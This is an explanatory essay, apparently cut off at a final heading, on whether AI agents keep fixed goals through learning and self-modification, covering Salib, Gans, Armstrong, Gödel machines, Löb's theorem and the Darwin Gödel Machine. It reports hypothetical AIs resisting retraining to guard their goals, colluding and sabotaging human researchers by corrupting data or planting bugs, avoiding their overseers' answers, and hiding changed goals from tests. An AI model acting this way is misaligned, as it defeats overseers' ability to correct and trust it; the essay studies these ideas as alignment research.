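Even if a fixed goal doesn't limit intelligence, the process that makes an AI intelligent may not give it one. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (nostalgebraist, 2022) raises this possibility. Discussions of AI risk often assume that an AI will have one goal that nothing inside it can alter, held in an outer layer that decides how to use the AI's abilities. But this layer doesn't explain the abilities. An AI that wants paperclips would be good at chess because of its chess routine, not because it wants paperclips. People don't seem to have such a layer. Their goals often change, sometimes with their approval, yet they became far more capable than other apes.

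This comparison shows that great ability doesn't require a fixed goal. It doesn't show that people would have been less able with one.

One answer in the discussion of the post is that an agent with changing goals would have a reason to make them stable, because each temporary goal would be achieved more fully if it lasted. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. As a woman she turns a switch on, and as a werewolf she turns it off, so neither gets much done. Once she is capable enough, human Alice may find a cure or chain up the werewolf, or the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal. A garden machine that planted pear trees in one decade and felled them for timber in the next would have the same problem. Changing goals can also reduce what an agent achieves, especially in projects that take years.

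The post's author doubted that agents with fixed goals are more effective. Engineers who train an AI usually inspect the result, improve the data and try again, because a powerful optimiser tends to exploit any flaw in its target. A capable AI without a fixed goal might see the same danger in turning itself into such an optimiser. This is a good reason for it to be cautious, but it might go ahead if it were confident that it had specified the right goal.

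Another answer is that training favours a single goal. Ruthenis (2022), in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, considers an algorithm that trains an agent to do well by some measure R in a sufficiently diverse set of environments. Ruthenis argues that any other goal would eventually distract the agent from R and make it fail, so training would produce an agent that pursues R. A critic replied that a smart agent could care about something correlated with R and do equally well in training, so we can't infer from this argument which goal the agent would have. The argument also depends on the environments being diverse enough to expose every distraction, and those in an actual training run might not be. A later review of the post predicts that any general pull towards a fixed goal will be tiny compared with the pull towards goals that people deliberately specify, because what AI systems learn has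 always depended enormously on their training data.

A third contributor to the discussion describes how a new goal could make an agent more capable. Learning systems may acquire many values, each suited to particular situations, and then meet a situation where none of them helps much. For example, someone with ordinary values, such as kindness and not stealing, might not know which charity to support. She considers utilitarianism, the view that she should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, and finds that it helps. It also requires actions her older values forbid, so she modifies it until it fits with them. She can now make decisions she couldn't make before.

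She gains this ability because her earlier values left a gap. An agent with a utility function has no such gap, so it needs no new value to tell it what to prefer. It may still have trouble calculating how well an outcome scores, but it can improve by learning. Permanent values are therefore more likely to hold back an AI with a loose collection of values, like a person's, than one whose goal already covers every case.

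## The view that guarding a goal can mean refusing to learn or improve

An agent with a fixed goal normally has a reason to become more capable, but an upgrade can put the goal at risk. Suppose the garden machine runs on a neural network and could train a much larger one to replace it. The new network would be a far better gardener, but training might give it a goal other than growing tomatoes. The machine could protect its goal by staying as it is.

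Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks many AIs would choose not to improve until they had solved alignment, the problem of getting a more capable system to pursue one's goals. People who build AI face this problem, and Salib argues that an AI would face it too with any improved AI it built or became.

### When an upgrade is worth the risk

Suppose an upgrade would multiply what the machine can achieve by k, the machine thinks its goal would survive with probability p, and nobody grows tomatoes if the goal is lost. If the machine's present achievement counts as 1, its expected achievement after the upgrade is p × k. If the upgrade triples what it can achieve and p is 0.25, it expects 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is less than it achieves now, so it waits. It breaks even when p is one third and goes ahead if p is higher.

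The threshold depends on the machine's circumstances. A machine that already grows half of the best possible crop can at most double it, so the risk is worth taking only if the probability of success is above one half. If a machine is about to lose half its land to a neighbour's machine, waiting is worth only half its current crop, so a chance to triple the current crop is worth the risk at any probability above one sixth.

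The machine has more reason to wait if it can study the problem first. Suppose it puts p at 0.4 today and expects a year's research to raise it to 0.8. It values each year at 0.9 times the one before, so a constant yearly crop of 1 is worth 10 in total. Upgrading now is worth 0.4 × 3 × 10 = 12. Waiting a year is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 3 × 10) = 22.6, so the machine waits even though 0.4 is above one third.

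An agent that maximises its expected achievement will not always be this careful with its goal. Suppose it could triple its abilities five times in a row, with a 0.4 chance of keeping its goal each time. Accepting all five upgrades would raise its expected achievement to (0.4 × 3)⁵, or about 2.5 times the present level, so it would rather accept them all than none, even though its goal would have only about a 1% chance of surviving. An agent with unlimited ambitions might take this gamble, but one that had nearly achieved its goal would have little reason to.

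### Why copying the goal may not be enough

The machine could try to give its successor the same goal. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips copies its reward function, the code that scored it during training, into a more powerful AI. If the function rewards an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two AIs will compete for steel. Salib expects such self-centred goals to be typical, because an AI would learn little from a reward it received whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip.

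The two AIs could instead share one running copy of the reward function, or the first could become the second by training further. Their rewards would always agree, but their goals might still differ because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that only accompanied the reward in training. In an experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarcer than chests during training, so collecting every key let the AI open more chests. When the researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

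Salib supposes that the paperclip AI learned to value bending metal because bending earned it rewards. Its successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips and so earns more reward, but that doesn't help an AI that values bending. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among billions of weights, and Salib points out that people don't know how to do this either.

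This gives a trained network a reason to avoid some kinds of learning, as well as being completely replaced. If its goals and its knowledge of gardening are stored in the same weights, training it on a new type of soil could change both. It could still learn from the garden diary in its input, because that doesn't change its weights.

Salib, writing online as petersalib, argued that changing itself is as risky for an AI as building a separate successor, because an AI that had acquired a new goal would not want to change back. He allowed that an AI might be able to predict such a change just before it happened and stop improving itself, but he was not sure.

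Some improvements, such as running on faster chips or making exact copies of itself, seem much safer for the machine. Salib answers that copies with self-centred goals would compete, and that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members want. He also thinks greater speed could change an AI's priorities, just as a human mind running thousands of times faster might struggle with the slow world around it. These answers are less convincing than his argument about retraining. Faster chips need not change the machine's weights, and a machine whose goal is to have as many tomatoes grown as possible, no matter who grows them, would welcome copies of itself.

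An AI with a simple goal written in code would also risk less by improving itself, since it could copy the code and perhaps prove that its successor would follow it. Salib's argument therefore applies best to trained networks whose goals nobody can read. It is less reassuring about an AI that single-mindedly pursues a simple goal, like the one in the paperclip story.

### Gans's economic model

An earlier argument reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines an economy in which a stronger agent can take everything from a weaker one. An AI that wants paperclips starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. If F(y) is the total resources of everyone weaker than y, and c(y) is the cost of reaching strength y, the AI chooses y to make

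F(y) − c(y)

as large as possible. If each increase in strength brings in more than it costs, the AI keeps going until it is stronger than everyone and can take everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs with goals of their own, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Once switched on, this specialist becomes stronger than the paperclip AI and takes its resources. The paperclip AI foresees that it would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It will build research specialists, because they have no power to take its resources. They won't build a power specialist either, because it would take their resources too.

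Gans doubts that it would work for the paperclip AI to order the specialist to hand over what it took and then switch itself off. The specialist could never be quite certain that its job was done, and it could not undo a shutdown, so it would probably keep gathering power, using resources that could have become paperclips.

The result depends heavily on the assumption about specialists. Gans acknowledges that the takeover becomes possible again if an AI can gain power as a single system while keeping its original goal. Salib also finds the assumption debatable and does not rely on it. Even if it holds, Gans's AI refuses only one kind of improvement and is still eager to do research.

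### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that an AI's behaviour will depend on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk that an improved version would not share its goal, and aligning that version with its goal. Six orders are possible.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
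| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without pausing | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

The ratings are not entirely consistent. An AI that learns to see the risk, then to align, then to improve can improve safely as soon as it can improve at all, like the AIs in the last two rows. It is unclear why Salib rates it as less dangerous than those AIs.

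Salib thinks AIs will most likely become able to see the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment. To improve itself deliberately, an AI must know that it has goals and that a more capable system might pursue them in unexpected ways. Salib argues that an AI that understands this can also see the risk. Improvement also requires skill in machine-learning research, so it should come later. Alignment should come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that is both capable and aligned. If alignment proved easier than improvement, AIs could improve without pausing, but Salib expects that people would then soon solve alignment too.

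The argument is weaker when it moves from an AI seeing the risk to the AI acting on it. Salib notes that most people can understand the usual arguments about AI risk, and that language models such as GPT-4 can explain them. But a model that can explain why an agent should protect its goal may not have a goal of its own to protect.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

Even if every AI preferred to wait, competition might push them all to improve themselves, as it may be doing to the companies that build AI. But Salib thinks AIs could cooperate more easily than people. They might be able to show one another their code, and exact copies could predict each other's decisions. At first, only one or a few AIs might be able to improve themselves. He suggests AIs might even hold back human researchers by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. They would have an extra reason to, because people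 tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

Salib notes that showing code helps only if the other AI can understand it. This creates a tension in his argument, because AIs that could read one another's goals well enough to trust a promise could probably check a successor's goals too, and would have less reason to avoid improving themselves. AIs that couldn't read one another's goals might still be able to verify something simpler, such as that nobody was running a large training job.

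The agreement would also have to include every AI capable of improving itself. The AI that cared least about keeping its goal might be the first to break the agreement. As that AI grew stronger, the others would have more to lose by waiting, like the garden machine whose neighbour was about to take half its land. They might then accept upgrades they would otherwise have refused.

### Agents that switch off their own learning

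Agents that learn their goals as they operate have a more direct reason to stop learning. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent judges the future by its present utility function, so if new evidence would replace that function, the agent will want to turn itself into a non-learner first.

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) imagines a system that learns from labelled examples which outcomes people value. It currently gives high ratings to a world full of cheap robots that imitate happy people, but it predicts that further examples would lower these ratings and lead it to build fewer robots. If it can, it may delete the part of its code that learns from examples, because it would then build more robots. Designers could try to protect that code, but Soares thinks it would be hard to trust the protection once the system was powerful enough to understand and modify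 itself.

Designers can create this incentive by accident. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong borrows the choice between "cake or death" from a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An agent considers it equally likely that it ought to bake cakes or that it ought to kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which goal is right.

Suppose the agent scores every outcome by its present mixture of the two goals. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, because that scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and baking a cake scores only 0.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, which scores 0.5, or cause three deaths, which scores 1.5, depending on the answer. The average is 1, which is less than 1.5, so the agent would rather not ask.

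A realistic agent may also have a reason to stop exploring. Designers often make a learning system try a random action occasionally so that it does not settle on mistaken beliefs about the world. Suppose the garden machine has to plant random varieties on a tenth of its land. It estimates that its favourite variety yields 0.7 of the best possible crop and that a random one yields 0.4 on average, so the rule lowers its expected yield by 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.03 a year. If it expects to gain only 0.01 a year from what it learns, it has a reason to delete the rule. But that expectation depends on the beliefs that the experiments would test, so if an untried variety could yield 0.9, the machine might never find out.

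These changes affect an agent's abilities differently. A gardening machine that has stopped learning what its goal should be can still learn about soil and weather and may remain excellent at gardening, but one that has stopped exploring may become worse at it than its rivals.

### Uncertainty about one fixed goal

Designers can remove an agent's incentive to stop learning a goal by making it treat the right goal as a fixed fact that it does not yet know. The cake agent then judges each possible world by the goal that is right in that world. If it asks, it produces one cake where cake is right and three deaths where death is right, for an average value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. It therefore asks, because it can get at most 1.5 without asking.

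This works only if the agent cannot influence which goal counts as right. Suppose it is already sure that the programmer would say "cake", but its design keeps both probabilities at one half until it hears the answer. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent chooses to stay ignorant. Armstrong's remedy is a rule called "conservation of expected ethics". No action may change the probability that the agent expects, on average, to give a goal later. If the agent knows what its programmer would say, it must already believe what hearing the answer would lead it to believe. Armstrong adds that the rule must also hold conditionally on any other fact, or the agent might still avoid hearing something like "the right goal is the harder one".

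Armstrong, Leike and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small simulated world in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). The agent plays a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. It moves around a grid of twelve squares and loses 0.1 points per move. Reaching the money earns 10 points if banking is the right goal, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if the agent asked.

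One agent treated the right goal as whatever its mother would say, whether or not it asked her. It went straight to the stethoscope and got a reward of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The other agent gave each goal a probability of one half until it asked a parent. It learned to avoid both parents and take the money, which it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, although its reward under the right goal was −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the right goal depends only on the environment and the agent has no control over it. Let R be a possible goal, μ a possible environment and h the agent's history. The probability that R is right must then be

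P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum covers every possible environment. The agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. The agent therefore cannot expect any action to push its beliefs towards a goal that is easier to achieve.

An agent can still gain by manipulating its learning even if its actions can't change the average result. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program will play, and the program is supposed to want that side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. It is still equally likely to end up wanting White or Black to win, but it gains because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

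Armstrong and colleagues suggest a way to modify any learning process so that the agent can't influence which goal it learns. For example, if an agent's goal is whatever is written in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write an easy goal there itself. If its goal is instead whatever someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

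Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while the agent is running, the agent will almost certainly be able to steer it. The remedy therefore requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". An agent built this way has no reason to stop learning what its goal is, but it would still resist its makers' attempts to correct its learning rule. Uncertainty about the goal also doesn't remove the agent's reason to stop exploring, which comes from its beliefs about the world.

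### AI's part in building its successors

Salib, who first posted his argument in 2023, predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any say. By then they would understand the danger of improving themselves but not yet know how to align an improved version. This prediction can now be partly tested.

AI systems already do much of the work of building new ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the model Claude now writes 80% of the code at Anthropic, the AI company that makes it, and the main constraint has become how fast people can review that code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether a model can reproduce published research results from the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum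 score fifteen months later. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development.

Companies' measurements of their own work deserve some caution. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about how people used Anthropic's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing its sample size, question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The 26% figure also depends on what counts as leading a piece of research. Even so, these reports show no sign of a plateau.

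They are weak evidence about agents that guard a goal. Salib's prediction applies only if AIs have a say, and people still decide which models to train. He warned that people might push AI beyond human level without help from self-improving AIs. By human level, he meant doing every cognitive task as well as an average person, which current systems may not yet manage. He also excluded AIs that people use as tools for AI research and that do not understand their own goals.

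Claude may not have a lasting goal that a successor could threaten. Even if it does, its work on new models doesn't show that it considered the threat and accepted it, because it might expect its successors to share its goal, or care more about following instructions than about protecting that goal. A plateau would not have proved Salib right either, since a shortage of chips or data could have caused one. A more direct test would let an AI choose whether to undergo further training, and vary how likely the training was to change its goal. An AI guarding its goal should become less willing to undergo the training as that risk increased.

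## Whether a goal survives when an agent rewrites itself

An agent can judge an upgrade worth the risk, take every precaution, and still end up with a different goal. Suppose the garden machine rewrites its own code once a month, and each new version writes the next. The first version wants all later versions to grow tomatoes, but it carries out only the first rewrite. After that, whether the goal survives depends on what its successors do and what kinds of successors they are willing to create.

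### How small risks add up

If each rewrite independently has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Errors are also hard to reverse, because a version whose goal has accidentally changed will protect the new goal as carefully as earlier versions protected the original.

The result is very different if each version is better at avoiding errors than the one before. Suppose the chance of error is 1% at the first rewrite, 0.5% at the second, 0.25% at the third and so on. These chances never add up to more than 2%, so the goal has at least a 98% chance of surviving any number of rewrites. But the risk has to shrink fast enough. If the chances of error are 1%, then a half, a third and a quarter of 1%, and so on, their total grows without limit. The goal will then almost certainly be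 lost eventually, though it would still have about an 87% chance of surviving a million rewrites.

The risks of successive rewrites may not be independent. Suppose every version uses the same method to check its successor, and the only doubt is whether that method works. If there is a 99% chance that it works, there is a 99% chance that the goal survives all hundred rewrites. The machine therefore has good reason to look for a method it can rely on every time, and mathematical proof is the obvious candidate.

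### Rewriting only after a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a self-improving program around this idea. At the start, the program has one part that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its designers also give it axioms, statements that it can use in proofs without proving them first. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and its utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect for the rest of its life:

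u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the last moment of the machine's life, and E is the average over what might happen. The machine tries out possible rewrites and proofs until it can prove, for some moment t, that

u(switch to the new program at t) > u(keep the present program at t).

It then switches. The new program can replace anything in the old one, including the part that searches for proofs.

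Under this rule, the value of keeping the present program includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, because it would go on searching. The garden machine would not install a rewrite that raised the crop by 5% if that meant losing the chance of a 20% improvement next week. The value of switching likewise includes the effects of every later rewrite the new program will make. A single proof therefore covers the whole chain of later versions, and the machine needs no separate check on changes to the way it rewrites itself.

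A Gödel machine can replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better by the standard of the old one. It can also give up learning. Schmidhuber mentions environments where the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. There, it might delete most of its software, including its proof searcher.

The machine will miss some good rewrites. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for arithmetic proves every true statement of arithmetic. Some helpful rewrites may therefore have no proof, and others may have proofs too long to find in time. This doesn't trouble Schmidhuber, because people couldn't prove those rewrites useful either. He also points out that the machine only has to prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on, not calculate its exact value.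 For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the change.

A more serious limitation for goal preservation is that a proof is only as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms describe frost wrongly, the garden machine could prove that a rewrite will help and then lose the whole crop. Schmidhuber's theorem that each rewrite is the best available also assumes that the axioms do not contradict one another. The machine cannot prove this from those axioms, and the same limitation makes it hard for one machine to trust another that reasons the same way.

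### Löb's theorem and the successor problem

Let T be a system of axioms and rules of proof that includes ordinary arithmetic. Anyone who uses T presumably thinks that whatever it proves is true. But according to a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, T can prove this about a particular statement S only if it can already prove S:

If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S.

If T could prove that any proof it gave of 1 = 2 would be correct, then by Löb's theorem it would prove that 1 = 2. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true, or even that it will never prove 1 = 2.

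Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, showed why this matters to a machine that builds its own successors. They wanted to describe agents that would approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which would approve similar agents in turn, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward design fails. For the garden machine, the difficulty arises as follows:

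1. The machine acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe for the tomatoes.
2. It wants to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will meet situations and think of plans that the machine cannot foresee.
4. It therefore has to reason in general terms: the successor will act only when T proves that the action is safe, and whatever T proves safe is safe.
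5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the last part of this only for actions that it can already prove safe.

The machine cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It could add to its proof system, T, an axiom stating that whatever T proves is true. The stronger system, T+1, would let it approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T+1. If the designers start the machine with a hundred such axioms, each covering the system before it, each generation has to use a weaker system than the last. After a hundred generations the axioms run out, and the last machine cannot approve even a successor that uses T.

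A successor using the same system might still keep the goal and grow tomatoes forever, even though the machine couldn't prove in advance that it would. The obstacle also seems less serious for modest rewrites. If a new program does exactly what the old one did but faster, the machine can compare the two step by step without assuming that everything T proves is true. Schmidhuber, too, expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones. But to become far more intelligent, an agent will eventually need a successor whose decisions it cannot work out beforehand.

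Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but thought these only partly solved the underlying puzzle. Their methods worked best in settings without chance and did not settle how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

### Trusting a successor without proof

People trust one another without proof, and a machine might do the same. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for an agent that assigns probabilities to statements rather than requiring certainty. The garden machine might be 99.9% confident that whatever T proves is true, and approve its successor on that basis. The risk need not add up over generations, because they would all depend on T, and if T is sound, it is sound for all of them.

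Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport took up that question in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that version. An agent's properties "tile" if earlier versions always trust later ones.

Having the same goal is not enough for this kind of trust. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. But once an ordinary agent has seen heads, it has nothing to gain by paying, so it refuses. If it could, the agent would therefore rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay, because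 it does not trust its later self to follow the better policy, even though both want money.

Agents that follow updateless decision theory avoid this conflict. Such an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to in advance, so it pays the $10 and has no reason to rewrite itself. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, covering every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. For any plan that involves a rewrite, another plan produces the same behaviour without one, and the two are equally good.

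They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out everything it will ever do, which no real agent could, so it never has to trust anyone. In another of their theorems, the agent makes each decision when the time comes. It knows that its later self will use the same decision rule, but not what that self will choose, and it still has no reason to modify itself. This is much closer to what the garden machine needs, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Each rewrite can change the agent's response to only one observation, and cannot lead to further rewrites. The agent must also be able to judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

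Demski and colleagues would relax these assumptions by starting from logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It would let an agent be uncertain about the results of calculations it has not had time to do, including those its successors will do. This approach has two problems. First, the agent's earliest probabilities can be almost anything, so it would be unwise to follow the commitments it would have made at the start. Second, at any given time the agent has assigned probabilities to only a limited number of statements, and a complete description of its later beliefs is too long to be one of them. Demski and colleagues describe a modification that deals with the second problem, and they conjecture that a few further conditions would lead to a more realistic theorem. They present their work as mathematical sketches that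 are still far from offering practical advice.

They also expect that any realistic theorem about learning agents will still include some limits on self-modification. An agent can learn from experience whether a temporary change was a good idea, but it can never have seen all the consequences of a permanent one. A machine that fixed its own goal forever would therefore have to rely on reasoning alone to judge whether that was wise.

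### Agents that choose slightly badly

A machine might choose a slightly worse successor than the best one available, even if it knows exactly what that successor would do. Everitt and colleagues proved that later versions of a realistic agent serve its original goal as well as the first, but only if every choice is perfect. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens when an agent's choices are imperfect.

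They used the same model, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before and an agent can earn at most 1/(1 − γ). An imperfect optimiser may choose a plan whose total value is as much as ε below that of the best one. Tětek and colleagues asked how much worse its policy at step t could be than its original policy would have been in the same situation. They found that the loss, counted from step t onwards, could reach

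ε/γᵗ⁻¹,

up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ), at which point the agent achieves nothing at all.

The loss can grow because the agent gives less weight to the distant future. At the first step, a loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε today will tolerate a much larger one later. Suppose the garden machine makes one decision a year, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, so the most it can achieve is 10. It could choose a chain of successors that grow perfect crops of tomatoes for 66 years and then none ever again. In the first year, that ending counts as a loss of only 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or about 0.0096, which is less than ε, even though a family living there in year 67 would get no tomatoes at all.

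Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too little concern for the future. These flaws have a different effect. Suppose the machine misjudges each year's score by up to 0.01. It might overrate a bad plan by 0.01 and underrate a good one by the same amount, so it could lose 0.02 a year, or 0.02/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 in total. The table compares the worst cases for the two kinds of machine.

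| Year | Largest loss from imperfect choices | Largest loss from a slightly wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 21 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 41 | 0.68 | 0.2 |
| 61 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) | 0.2 |

The machine with the slightly wrong goal does worse at first, but it never accepts a successor that is worse by that goal. The theorem for perfect optimisers still applies to it, so its later versions pursue the same slightly wrong goal just as well as it did. Wrong beliefs can do more harm. If the machine's probabilities for what it will observe next are off by up to 0.01, it could lose about 1.65 of the possible 10, but this limit doesn't rise over time either. An imperfect optimiser's losses can grow over time, because each version can accept a successor that is a little less faithful to the goal.

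The imperfect optimiser's loss can grow only because it can rewrite itself. If the machine had to make each year's decision with its original program, and that program was never more than 0.01 short of the best in any situation, the loss would stay within 0.01. Once it can choose its successors, the small margin applies to the plan as a whole, and nearly all of the loss can fall on later years or on an unlikely event. For example, the machine might install a policy that works well unless a one-in-a-thousand kind of drought occurs, after which it permanently stops gardening.

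These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimiser will decline like this. They also assume that the agent can rewrite itself in any way at any time and that nobody can correct it. How fast the agent declines depends heavily on how much it cares about the future. If γ is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the garden machine's small margin of error could lead to the loss of everything only after more than 900 years.

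An agent that knew about this weakness might choose not to rewrite itself, like the cautious AIs that Salib describes. Tětek and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that knowing would necessarily help, since the agent would make the same small errors when thinking about its own errors. Their result mainly undermines the hope that an almost perfect agent would keep its goal almost perfectly. Any real agent will choose imperfectly, so it would need another safeguard, such as a rule that every successor must meet the original standard in every later year. Checking whether a successor met that standard would again require a proof or a test.

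### Replacing proof with tests

Researchers who build self-improving programs have mostly given up on proving that a change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proof impossible in practice for most changes to an AI system. For example, an extra tool for running tests could confuse a coding program if it was designed for a different set-up, even though the benefit might seem obvious. Their system instead makes the change and measures the result.

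The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to write and edit code. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent examines records of its performance on a set of programming problems, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. It also keeps versions with mediocre scores, since one of them may later lead to something better.

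After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included better tools for editing files and a way for the agent to review its own solutions. The system did less well when the original agent, rather than improved versions of it, made all the changes, so the program's growing skill did help it to improve itself further. The system also did less well when it kept only the latest version instead of an archive.

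*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other systems that extend the approach. The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine comes closer to the intended design of the original Gödel machine, in which an agent's value included all its later rewrites.

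These results show that a program can improve by rewriting itself without proving anything, but they show little about whether a goal would survive. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its language model, the problems it had to solve, or the procedure for choosing which agents to develop. If anything in the system corresponds to a final goal, it is the aim of scoring well on those problems, which survived because it was part of the fixed procedure and the agents could not alter it. Some designs leave less of the system fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes one called Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can also be modified.

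A test of programming skill also doesn't directly measure an agent's goals. If one of the new agents had gained an extra goal that didn't lower its score, the system would have kept that agent. To check whether a goal has survived, designers would need tests in which an agent with a different goal would behave differently. For example, the garden machine's successor might pass every test in a greenhouse full of tomatoes, then plant beans once it had its own field.

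With suitable tests, a machine could plausibly keep the risk of accepting a successor that had lost the goal low through any number of rewrites. Suppose such a successor would reveal the loss in 1% of tests, independently each time. Its chance of passing 459 tests in a row would be 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%, and each further 69 tests would halve that chance. If the machine ran 459 tests at the first rewrite and added 69 at each later one, its risk of error would fall at least as fast as the series 1%, 0.5%, 0.25%, and the total would stay below 2% forever. The hundredth rewrite would need about 7,300 tests, which is manageable for software.

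The calculation depends on that first 1%, which nobody would know in practice. If a changed goal showed up in only one test in a million, the machine would need about 4.6 million tests at the first rewrite for the same assurance. If the successor could recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, its new goal might never show up in one. A proof would avoid this weakness by covering situations that nobody had thought of testing, but only if its axioms correctly described the successor and its surroundings. Nobody knows how to write an axiom that defines what it means for a language model with billions of weights to want tomatoes.

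## Whether a goal keeps its meaning when knowledge grows

An agent could copy its goal perfectly into every successor and still lose track of what the goal means. A goal refers to things in the agent's model of the world, such as tomatoes, and learning can replace that model. The goal's terms may then match nothing in the new model, or match several things.

*Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, illustrates this with a machine that makes diamond, because diamond seems much easier to define than something like happiness. Suppose the engineers think of carbon as a basic substance and tell the machine to make as much of its clear, hard form as possible. The machine then learns that carbon is made of atoms, and that in diamond each carbon atom bonds with four others. Later it learns that atoms are made of smaller particles. Every carbon atom has six protons, and most have six neutrons,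 but a rare kind, carbon-14, has eight.

Suppose engineers told a machine to make as much diamond as possible when all carbon atoms seemed to weigh the same. Making the most kilograms of diamond and making the most atoms of diamond would have seemed like the same goal. But two extra neutrons in every nucleus would make a diamond about a sixth heavier without adding any atoms. A machine that counts kilograms might go to great trouble to add those neutrons, while one that counts atoms would not. The original instruction doesn't specify which goal the engineers meant.

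An agent also can't choose a new goal by judging the candidates against its present goal, because the present goal gives no score to outcomes described in terms of protons and neutrons. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues avoids this problem because its utility function scores histories of actions and observations, which keep the same form whatever the agent believes about matter.

### De Blanc's method

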